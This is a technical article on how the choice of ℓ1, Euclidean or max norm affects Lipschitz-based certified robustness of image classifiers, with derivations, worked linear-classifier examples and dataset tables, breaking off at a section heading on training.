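# Norm choice and input dimension in Lipschitz-based robustness arguments

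## Norms, Lipschitz constants and the guarantee they give

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen so that the prediction changes even though a person would see the same picture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two groups who worked independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They also offered a first explanation by treating the network as a chain of operators and bounding how much the operators could amplify a change to the input. The bounds they found were very large.

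A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a network can amplify a change in its input. If the constant is small, the network's scores cannot change quickly, so a prediction that wins by a wide margin survives every sufficiently small perturbation, including untested ones. But whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it, and changing the norm can weaken the guarantee by a factor as large as the square root of the number of input dimensions.

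### Three ways to measure a perturbation

The perturbation is a vector δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, where the input dimension d is the number of input values. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary length. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value of any entry. All three are ℓp norms, which have the form (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), with the max norm as the limit when p grows without bound.

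In two dimensions, the set of perturbations of size at most 1 is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) in ℓ1, a disc of radius 1 in ℓ2, and a square with corners at (±1, ±1) in ℓ∞. The diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square. The point (1, 1) has size 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. For an image, an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by the full amount at once, whereas an ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values.

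Researchers have not settled on one norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the Euclidean norm because it is among the most common. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, call the max-norm setting more critical and realistic. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, also chose the max norm, partly because Wong and colleagues had found that networks robust in that norm are also robust under measures closer to human perception. Neither norm matches what a viewer notices, because shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large perturbation in both.

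### The Lipschitz constant and the dual norm

A Lipschitz constant needs two norms, one for the input and one for the output. For a function f, it is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

with a stated norm on each side. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write K with the subscript p→q for a constant that takes ℓp on the input side and ℓq on the output side. They remark that mathematicians do not normally use this definition but that it helps in work on certified robustness.

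When f returns a single number, the output norm is the absolute value, so only the choice of input norm matters. The Lipschitz constant can then be described using the gradient, because a short step δ changes f by about ∇f · δ. For a fixed vector g, the largest value of g · δ over all δ of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of g. If the max norm limits δ, the best choice sets each δᵢ to +1 or −1 to match the sign of gᵢ, which gives |g₁| + … + |g_d|, the ℓ1 norm of g. If the ℓ1 norm limits δ, the best choice changes only the coordinate where g has its largest absolute value, which gives the max norm of g. If the Euclidean norm limits δ, the best step points along g, which gives the Euclidean norm of g. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

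Latorre and colleagues state that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on an open convex set equals the largest dual norm of its gradient on that set. For the upper bound, convexity keeps the straight line from y to x inside the set. The change in f is the integral of ∇f · (x − y) along this line, and the integrand never exceeds the dual norm of the gradient times ‖x − y‖. For the lower bound, as a step from any point in the direction that achieves the dual norm gets shorter, the ratio of output change to step size approaches that dual norm, so no smaller constant works. The Lipschitz constant of a scalar function is therefore its largest ℓ1 gradient norm under the max norm and its largest ℓ2 gradient norm under the Euclidean norm.

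Most networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended the formula to such functions and to functions with several outputs. At a kink, they replace the gradient with the generalized Jacobian, which contains every limit of derivatives at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. Ordinary backpropagation can compute this incorrectly. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 and returns a slope of 2 there. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the weights for which backpropagation fails in this way form a set of measure zero.

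### From a score margin to a radius

Let m be the score margin at an input, the difference between the largest and second-largest class scores. Suppose a perturbation δ lets some other class catch up with the top one. Then the gap of at least m between their two scores has to close. The cheapest way to close a gap of exactly m is to lower the top score by m/2, raise the rival by m/2 and leave all other scores alone. In the ℓp norm that change in the output has length

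((m/2)^p + (m/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p) · m/2.

If the network has Lipschitz constant L from ℓp to ℓp, its output moves by at most L‖δ‖ₚ. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ₚ < m · 2^(1/p) / (2L).

Zhang and colleagues prove the certificate in this form. The right-hand side is a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the prediction provably holds. It is m/(√2·L) in the Euclidean norm (the version Tsuzuku and colleagues had used earlier), m/(2L) in the max norm and m/L in ℓ1. Brau and colleagues write the same constant as a division by 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent. They also allow ‖δ‖ₚ to equal the radius, but the two scores can tie at that size, so the strict inequality is safer.

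The factor changes with p because L also bounds the output in ℓp. The max norm measures only the largest change among the scores, so a network with max-norm constant L can lower one score and raise another at rate L each, closing the gap at rate 2L. Under a Euclidean bound, two scores that move equally can each move at a rate of at most L/√2, so the gap closes at a rate of at most √2·L. Because this argument involves only two output scores, the factor stays between 1/2 and 1 whatever the number of inputs, and any dependence on input dimension must come through L and m.

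Zhang and colleagues also show that this is the largest radius that L and m alone can guarantee, since some function with that constant and margin changes its prediction at that distance. Knowing more about the network can give a larger radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a variant that bounds the difference between two scores directly. If the last layer is linear, the difference between scores t and i cannot change faster than the constant of the earlier layers times the Euclidean distance between their rows of weights. The factor of √2 is not needed because that difference is a scalar function.

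They used this variant to measure how much slack a certificate contains. For a network with ordinary training, they compared four quantities: the radius from their computed bound on L, the radius from the true global constant, the radius from the local constant near each input, and the size of the smallest perturbation an attack could find. Each was larger than the one before, by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, so almost all the slack came from the computed bound on L. They had to estimate the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, which can only underestimate them, so 39.9 is if anything too high and 1.82 too low.

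### A linear classifier in four dimensions

For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula in every norm. For example, a classifier with four input features, weights w = (4, −2, 2, 1) and offset b = −0.7 predicts class A when w·x + b is positive and class B when it is negative. At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the value is 2.5 − 0.7 = 1.8, so the prediction is A.

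To reach the boundary, a perturbation δ must satisfy w·δ = −1.8. Its smallest possible size is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for this distance, valid for every norm, to fit planes that separate two sets of points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2015), in *DeepFool*, based an attack on the Euclidean case, where the shortest route is the orthogonal projection onto the boundary.

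The largest absolute entry of w is 4, its Euclidean length is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, and its absolute entries sum to 9. The distances are 1.8/4 = 0.45 in ℓ1, 1.8/5 = 0.36 in ℓ2 and 1.8/9 = 0.2 in ℓ∞. The table gives the perturbation that achieves each distance, with its size in all three norms.

| Shortest in | Perturbation δ | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−0.45, 0, 0, 0) | **0.45** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
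| ℓ2 | (−0.288, 0.144, −0.144, −0.072) | 0.648 | **0.36** | 0.288 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.2** |

The ℓ1 attack changes only the input with the largest weight. The Euclidean attack moves each input in proportion to its weight. The max-norm attack moves all four inputs by the same amount and uses only the signs of the weights to choose the directions, so the input with weight 1 moves as far as the input with weight 4.

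The margin certificate gives the same numbers if class A's score is (w·x + b)/2 and class B's score is its negative. The margin is 1.8 and the max-norm constant is 9/2 = 4.5, so m/(2L) = 1.8/9 = 0.2, the true distance. If class A's score is instead w·x + b and class B's is fixed at zero, every prediction stays the same and the margin is still 1.8, but L doubles to 9 and the certificate drops to 0.1. It drops because the 2 in m/(2L) allows for a rival score that rises as fast as the top score falls, and here the rival score is constant. Bounding the difference of the two scores directly gives 0.2 in both cases.

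### Stacking layers

A deep network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network. Brau and colleagues describe constraining each layer like this as by far the most common way to build a 1-Lipschitz network, one whose constant is at most 1 by construction.

Luo and colleagues prove the product rule with a single norm throughout. With several norms, the rule holds only if each layer's output norm is the next layer's input norm. For example, suppose the first layer copies a number t four times, giving (t, t, t, t), and the second layer adds its four inputs and halves the sum. The first layer's constant is 1 with the max norm on its output. The second layer's constant is also 1 with the Euclidean norm on its input, because its weights (½, ½, ½, ½) have length 1. But together the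 layers send t to 2t, so their combined constant is 2, while the product of their constants is 1. With n copies and a second layer that divides the sum by √n, the combined constant would be √n.

For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm (the largest singular value of W) when inputs and outputs are both measured in the Euclidean norm. When both are measured in the max norm, it is the row-sum norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in any row. Multiplying spectral-norm caps for some layers by row-sum caps for others does not generally bound the network's Lipschitz constant, because the caps are for different norms.

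The norm may still change between layers if each layer's input is measured in the same norm as the previous layer's output. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, analyse networks whose first matrix has Lipschitz constant 1 from ℓp to the max norm and whose later matrices all have row-sum norm 1. The activation between matrices is GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within small groups and does not increase max-norm distances. Each output is then 1-Lipschitz for perturbations in ℓp, whichever p the first layer uses. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving partial differential equations, uses the Euclidean version and cautions that if each of k outputs has constant K, the vector of all k outputs can have a Euclidean constant as large as √k·K.

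### Certified accuracy

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a network that misclassifies an input with high confidence may still have a large certified radius there. Researchers therefore fix a radius and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. This is a lower bound on the share of inputs classified both correctly and robustly, because a prediction may be robust at the chosen radius even if its certified radius is smaller.

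The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values per image. Max-norm results are usually for radii of 2/255 and 8/255, as in Zhang and colleagues, and the usual Euclidean radius is 36/255. Digital images store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A max-norm radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight levels. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.141, allows a single value to change by up to 36 levels, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.65 of a level each.

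Papers often report accuracy under attack beside certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison includes a baseline network trained with interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the layers. At a max-norm radius of 8/255, the network classified 50.99% of unperturbed test images correctly and 31.27% under PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, and its certified accuracy was 29.19%. Its true robust accuracy at that radius lies between 29.19% and 31.27%, because PGD can miss a perturbation that works and certification can fail on a prediction that is robust.

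## What is lost when a Euclidean radius is converted to the max norm

The usual CIFAR-10 radii, 36/255 in the Euclidean norm and 2/255 or 8/255 in the max norm, describe sets of perturbations with different shapes, so comparing the numbers directly is misleading. A certified radius in either norm guarantees some radius in the other, but converting from the Euclidean norm to the max norm divides the guaranteed radius by √d, where d is the input dimension.

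### The factor √d

For every perturbation δ with d entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

Every perturbation δ of d inputs satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The proof compares the squares of these quantities. The squared Euclidean norm is the sum δ₁² + … + δ_d². One term equals ‖δ‖∞² and no term is negative, so the sum is at least ‖δ‖∞². Each of the d terms is at most ‖δ‖∞², so the sum is at most d · ‖δ‖∞². The left inequality becomes an equality when at most one entry is nonzero. The right one becomes an equality only when the perturbation changes every input by the same absolute amount.

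Suppose that no perturbation with Euclidean norm below r changes a prediction. If ‖δ‖∞ < r/√d, then ‖δ‖₂ < r, so the Euclidean radius r guarantees a max-norm radius of r/√d. It does not guarantee a larger one, because a perturbation that changes every input coordinate by exactly r/√d has Euclidean norm r, which the guarantee does not cover. The perturbations with max norm at most r/√d form the largest cube that fits inside a ball of radius r, touching the ball's surface only at the cube's corners.

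A similar inequality links any two ℓp norms. If p < q, then

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q.

For p < q, ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q)‖δ‖_q, because the p-th root of the average of |δᵢ|^p never falls as p grows. An ℓp radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓq radius of r/d^(1/p − 1/q), while an ℓq radius carries over to ℓp unchanged. The guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of √d from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ or from ℓ1 to ℓ2, and by a factor of d from ℓ1 to ℓ∞.

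*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) studies pairs of radii for which neither set of perturbations contains the other. This happens when the ℓp radius is larger than the ℓq radius but smaller than d^(1/p − 1/q) times it. With a max-norm radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every Euclidean radius between 0.031 and 1.74 meets the condition, and a certificate for either set then leaves part of the other uncovered. On ordinarily trained networks, Croce and Hein's attacks found adversarial examples in the uncovered parts. None of the examples from their ℓ1 attack lay inside their max-norm limit, and none from their max-norm attack lay inside their ℓ1 limit.

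Their definition of robustness also requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel can only get brighter, so in an image with many black pixels an attacker cannot reach every corner of the cube. The radius r/√d is still valid for such an image, though it may be smaller than necessary.

### The usual radii, converted

The table shows the conversion for four common image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and TinyImageNet is a smaller, lower-resolution version of ImageNet.

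| Dataset | Input dimension d | √d | Max-norm radius guaranteed by 36/255 in ℓ2 | Euclidean radius needed to guarantee 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 × 1 = 784 | 28 | 1.29/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.65/255 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.32/255 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 388 | 0.09/255 | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, 0.65/255 is less than one brightness level, the smallest change possible in a stored image, so the converted guarantee covers no stored image except the original. The Euclidean certificate also covers one-level changes to any 1,295 of the 3,072 values, since 1,296 such changes have a Euclidean norm of exactly 36/255.

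A max-norm radius converts to a Euclidean radius without shrinking, because ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. A max-norm radius of 8/255 is therefore also a Euclidean radius of 8/255, but that is only about 0.031, and the usual Euclidean radii are much larger. *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) reports certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, the smallest of which is 4.5 times 8/255. On ImageNet, researchers also use a Euclidean radius of 1, which is about 32 times 8/255. A max-norm guarantee at 8/255 is thus too small to count on the Euclidean benchmarks, just as a Euclidean guarantee at 36/255 is too small to count at 8/255 in the max norm.

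Converted radii come closer to the smaller max-norm benchmark, 2/255. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 108/255 converts to 1.95/255, just short of it. A 20-layer network trained by Singla and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 36.04% at the Euclidean radius, so it has at least that accuracy at 1.95/255 in the max norm. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, designed their networks only for the Euclidean norm, but the same conversion gives at least 55.8% for the largest one they trained on CIFAR-10 with extra synthetic images. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, also usually gives Euclidean certificates, and their radii shrink by the same factor when converted.

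### Matching radii by volume

The Euclidean radius of 36/255 came from comparing volumes. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) sets the Euclidean radius to √(d/π) times the max-norm radius, so that the two sets of perturbations have roughly equal volume. On MNIST, a max-norm radius of 0.1 becomes a Euclidean radius of 1.58. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses the same rule for its Euclidean radii of 1.58, 3.16 and 4.74 on MNIST.

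For CIFAR-10, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* converts a max-norm radius of 2/255 to a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The volume rule gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels, and gives about 62.5/255 if d counts all 3,072 colour values. The customary Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10 is therefore small even by this rule.

Equal volume is also a much weaker relation than containment. To contain every perturbation of max norm at most ε, a Euclidean ball needs a radius of √d · ε, and the volume rule gives a radius smaller by a factor of √π, about 1.77. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that when a cube and a ball have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share tends to zero as d grows. This happens because a point chosen uniformly from the cube usually has a Euclidean norm near 0.58 · √d · ε, while the ball of exactly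 equal volume has a radius of only about 0.48 · √d · ε, so almost all of the cube lies outside the ball.

The paper concludes that, in high dimensions, full protection against max-norm attacks may give no protection against Euclidean ones. This is right for an attacker who can use the whole Euclidean ball with the same volume as the max-norm cube, but too strong for smaller attacks, because the Euclidean ball of radius ε always lies inside the cube, even though it fills a negligible share of the cube's volume.

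### The loss for a particular network

A function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm is √d-Lipschitz in the max norm, and no smaller factor works for every such function. An example is f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d. Every entry of its gradient is 1/√d, so the gradient has Euclidean norm 1 and ℓ1 norm √d. Raising every input by t raises f by √d · t, so the Lipschitz constant of f in the max norm is √d.

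The other claim would be that a given network loses a factor of √d, and this is usually false. Take a linear classifier with two classes, let m be its score margin at some input, and let g be the gradient of the difference between its two scores. The Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is m/‖g‖₂ and the max-norm distance is m/‖g‖₁. The first is larger than the second by a factor of

‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂,

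which lies between 1 and √d, by the general inequality with p = 1 and q = 2. This ratio is the real loss for that classifier. Dividing the Euclidean distance by √d gives the right answer only when the ratio is √d, and is otherwise pessimistic.

The four-input classifier of the previous section has a ratio of 9/5 = 1.8, slightly below √4 = 2. Converting its Euclidean distance of 0.36 gives a guaranteed max-norm radius of 0.18, while the true max-norm distance is 0.2.

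Three kinds of gradient cover the range of possible losses:

- If g has a single nonzero entry, its ℓ1 and Euclidean norms are equal and the ratio is 1. Only one input matters, and an attacker gains nothing from moving the others.
- If g has k entries of size a and the rest are zero, its ℓ1 norm is k·a and its Euclidean norm is √k·a. The ratio is √k, whatever the value of d.
- If the entries of g are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·σ, about 0.8σ. For large d, the ℓ1 norm is therefore close to 0.8·σ·d and the Euclidean norm is close to σ·√d, so the ratio is about 0.8√d.

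The next table applies these ratios to a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, at an input whose Euclidean distance to the boundary is exactly 36/255.

| Gradient | ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ | Max-norm distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | 1 | 36/255 |
| 100 equal entries, the rest zero | 10 | 3.6/255 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | about 44 | 0.81/255 |
| 3,072 equal entries | 55.4 | 0.65/255 |

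The square of the ratio can be read as the number of inputs that effectively matter. For a Gaussian gradient it is 2d/π, or about 64% of all inputs. A gradient with no structure is therefore close to the worst case, and the conversion loses little only if the gradient is concentrated on a small share of the inputs.

In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so the ratio at a given input describes how much the conversion loses for perturbations small enough that the network is nearly linear over them. For the whole network, the corresponding quantity is the largest ℓ1 gradient norm divided by the largest Euclidean gradient norm. The two maxima may occur at different inputs, but their ratio still lies between 1 and √d.

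Training that controls the Euclidean norm does not determine where in this range a network falls, so that has to be measured. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, two-class models in which the score difference has a gradient of Euclidean norm exactly 1 near the boundary. The Euclidean certificate of such a model equals the true distance to the boundary. The loss in the max norm is then the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which can be anything from 1 to √d.

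### Early Euclidean networks in the max norm

Tsuzuku and colleagues gave an early example of a converted certificate. During training, they added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where L was an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant and c was the Euclidean radius they wanted. The correct class then had to outscore the others by enough to certify c. On MNIST, the median certified radius was 1.02, compared with 0.012 for an ordinarily trained network.

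Tsuzuku and colleagues converted their Euclidean radius of 1.02 to a max-norm radius of 0.036 by dividing it by 28, the square root of the 784 input dimensions. Kolter and Wong had used the same network and hyperparameters with a method that bounds the effect of max-norm perturbations directly, and had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples. Tsuzuku and colleagues accepted that their own result was worse in the max norm, though their method needed much less computation and applied to more kinds of network. Their result was better in the Euclidean norm, because a max-norm radius of 0.1 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.1, about a tenth of 1.02. Their certificate also ruled out every single-pixel attack on more than half of the test images, which Kolter and Wong's did not, because those images had Euclidean radii above 1 and a pixel cannot change by more than 1.

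The figure of 0.036 is a lower bound, since nobody measured the network's robustness to max-norm perturbations. If the network was close to linear around an image with a Euclidean distance of 1.02, a Gaussian gradient would put the max-norm distance at about 0.046. To reach 0.1, the ratio of the gradient's 1-norm to its 2-norm would have to be 10.2, which would happen if 104 of its 784 entries were equal and the rest were zero. Slack in the Euclidean certificate could also account for much of the gap. At the median, an attack found perturbations 1.72 times the certified radius. If the true Euclidean distance were 1.72 times 1.02, a Gaussian gradient would put the max-norm distance at about 0.079.

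Zhang and colleagues later cited this work as showing that standard Lipschitz networks give only a vanishingly small certified radius in the max norm. The MNIST figure is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it was obtained by training a network for Euclidean robustness and dividing its Euclidean radius by √d. It doesn't show how well a network would do if its layers were constrained in the max norm from the start.

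Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers with 3,072 input values per image, the same as CIFAR-10. The median certified radius was above 0.029. After they changed some layers, it rose above 0.08, while accuracy fell to 86%. A radius of 0.08 covers changing 400 input values by one brightness level each, but in the max norm it guarantees only about 0.37/255.

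### Starting from an ℓ1 certificate

Converting an ℓ1 radius to a Euclidean one also means dividing by √d, where d is the input dimension. In an appendix, Singla and colleagues convert an ℓ1 radius of 4, which Levine and Feizi had used on CIFAR images. They divide by 32√3 and get 0.072, about half the smallest radius they use for their own networks, 36/255 = 0.141. The appendix labels 32√3 as d, but it is √d, since d is 3,072 and its square root is 55.4. The result is still correct because the formula divides by √d. Converting the same ℓ1 radius to the max norm would mean dividing by d, which gives 0.33/255.

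Combining certificates in two norms can avoid the dependence on d. For a linear classifier, the ℓ1 distance to the boundary is m/‖g‖∞ and the max-norm distance is m/‖g‖₁. Each gᵢ² is at most ‖g‖∞ · |gᵢ|, so summing over i gives ‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖∞ · ‖g‖₁. The Euclidean distance m/‖g‖₂ is therefore at least the square root of the product of the other two distances, whatever the value of d. In the four-input example, the ℓ1 and max-norm distances of 0.45 and 0.2 guarantee a Euclidean distance of at least 0.3. The better of the two separate conversions guarantees only 0.225, and the true distance is 0.36.

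Croce and Hein prove a slightly sharper version for every ℓp norm. If a linear classifier's prediction is constant on the ℓ1 ball and on the max-norm ball, it is also constant on their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of points from the two. For some pairs of radii, the largest Euclidean ball inside the hull has 5.3 times the radius of the largest one inside the union of the two balls in 3,072 dimensions, and 3.8 times in 784 dimensions. A ReLU network is linear only within regions of its input space, so the radii in their guarantee cannot exceed the distance from the input to the edge of its region. They therefore trained networks to push those edges away from the training images.

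The linear prediction also matched the results of an experiment that did not enforce it. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network against several pairs of ℓ1 and max-norm radii whose product was constant. The two balls alone would give Euclidean radii from 0.13 to 0.44, depending on the pair, while their convex hull gives about 0.6 for every pair. The fine-tuned networks were similarly robust to Euclidean attacks, as the convex hull predicts. This supports the linear prediction, although withstanding these attacks does not prove that a network is robust.

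Adding an ℓ1 certificate to a Euclidean certificate of radius r does not increase the guaranteed max-norm radius. Among gradients of a given Euclidean length, one with d equal entries has the smallest maximum entry, so it gives the largest ℓ1 radius, but its max-norm radius is still only r/√d. To guarantee more than that, a method has to bound the ℓ1 norm of the gradient itself.

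## How gradient size in each norm grows with the number of inputs

The ℓ1 norm of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, one for each of the d inputs. An image with four times as many pixels gives a gradient with four times as many entries, so the norm grows unless the entries shrink enough to compensate. How fast they shrink depends on how the network's weights scale with d. Whether the network becomes easier to attack also depends on how the allowed perturbation scales with d.

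### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the precision of digital images. A stored image discards any detail finer than one brightness level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond when every input changes by less than that. A linear unit responds anyway. If it computes w·x and an attacker adds ε·sign(w), the output rises by

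ε‖w‖₁ = ε·a·d,

where a is the average absolute weight. The perturbation has max norm ε whatever the value of d, but its effect grows in proportion to d if a stays fixed.

Random noise of the same size moves the output much less. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by about ε‖w‖₂. The attack therefore moves the output about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far as noise does, and the same ratio gives the loss in converting a Euclidean radius. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random ±ε noise, it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. Training on attacked images reduced the error to 17.9%.

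To attack a deep network, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" replaced the linear model's weight vector w with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, and took one step of size ε along the signs of the gradient's entries. The paper called this the fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression, the step is exactly the worst perturbation of max-norm at most ε. On a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, a step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

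The growth in proportion to d assumes that weights stay the same size as inputs are added. But if their signs are unrelated to the input, w·x also grows, as √d, so the change an attack can cause grows only as √d relative to w·x. Scaling down all the weights doesn't alter this, because the scaling factor cancels in the max-norm distance to the boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖₁. That distance shrinks as 1/√d for random weights, but stays constant for a unit that averages many inputs carrying the same signal.

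### Counting paths through a random network

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed weight size with the size weights usually have at initialization. He initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks, gives the weights into a neuron mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of incoming connections. This keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer.

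The proof also assumes that weights in different layers are independent, weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated, no path passes through the same layer twice, and each ReLU is on half the time, independently of the weights. The assumptions about weights hold by design before training, and the one about ReLUs is a good approximation.

By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to one input is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. In the expected square of this sum, the cross terms between different paths vanish, because the paths differ in at least one weight and the weights are uncorrelated with mean zero. Along a single path, a neuron with n incoming connections contributes a factor of 2/n from its squared weight and 1/2 from its ReLU, for a product of 1/n.

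For example, a fully connected network with d inputs, hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons and one output has n₁·n₂ paths from each input. The expected square of each path's contribution is 1/(d·n₁·n₂), so the total for each input is 1/d, regardless of the hidden widths. Each gradient entry is therefore typically about 1/√d, which makes the Euclidean norm about 1, while the ℓ1 norm grows as √d. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, the ℓ1 norm is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 310 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

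The argument for other architectures uses a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among each neuron's n incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of following a given path is the product of the 1/n terms along it, which is also the expected square of that path's contribution to the gradient. The walk must end at some input, so these probabilities sum to 1, and so does the expected squared Euclidean norm of the gradient for any architecture that meets the assumptions. If every input has the same pattern of connection counts along its paths, each input receives an equal share, 1/d. This symmetry is exact in fully connected networks and holds in convolutional networks except near the image border. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, because their skip connections break the assumption about weights.

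The path count describes the gradient at a typical input, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends on the largest gradient at any input. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest gradient for wide networks without biases. For perturbations in any ℓp norm with p at least 2, the Lipschitz constant behaves like the dual norm of a standard Gaussian vector with d entries, apart from slow growth with depth. That is about √d for the Euclidean norm and 0.8d for the max norm. Both exceed the path-count estimates because the paper's variant of He initialization uses larger weights. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) also uses a variant, and multiplies its bounds by 1/√d to convert them to the usual initialization. Under either initialization, the max-norm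 constant is about 0.8√d times the Euclidean one, so nearly the full √d loss also occurs at the worst input at initialization.

For ℓ1 perturbations, the dual norm of the gradient is its largest entry. Dirksen and colleagues find that the Lipschitz constant is closer to the Euclidean norm of a Gaussian vector than to the vector's largest entry, which grows very slowly with d. So at some input, a single gradient entry must be about as large as the Euclidean norm of the whole gradient at a typical input.

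### Convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often with strided convolutions, which skip positions. The path count still applies, so striding does not slow the growth of the gradient's ℓ1 norm. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves with a different argument that random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth have adversarial examples, whatever their width.

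Average pooling changes how gradient size scales with the number of inputs, d. A layer that averages k values gives each a weight of 1/k, whereas random initialization would give weights of about 1/√k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that each such layer divides the Euclidean norm of the gradient by √k, provided that the averaged groups do not overlap. If average pooling alone reduces each channel to a single value, the ℓ1 norm stops growing with d. A smaller gradient improves robustness only if the score margin does not shrink with it. Averaging can meet this condition because it preserves whatever neighbouring values have in common.

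In one experiment, 20 CIFAR-10 networks were trained for each of three designs, which used average pooling, max pooling or striding. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. Their advantage was smaller than the theorem predicts, because training raised their gradients to about ten times their initial size.

### What training changes

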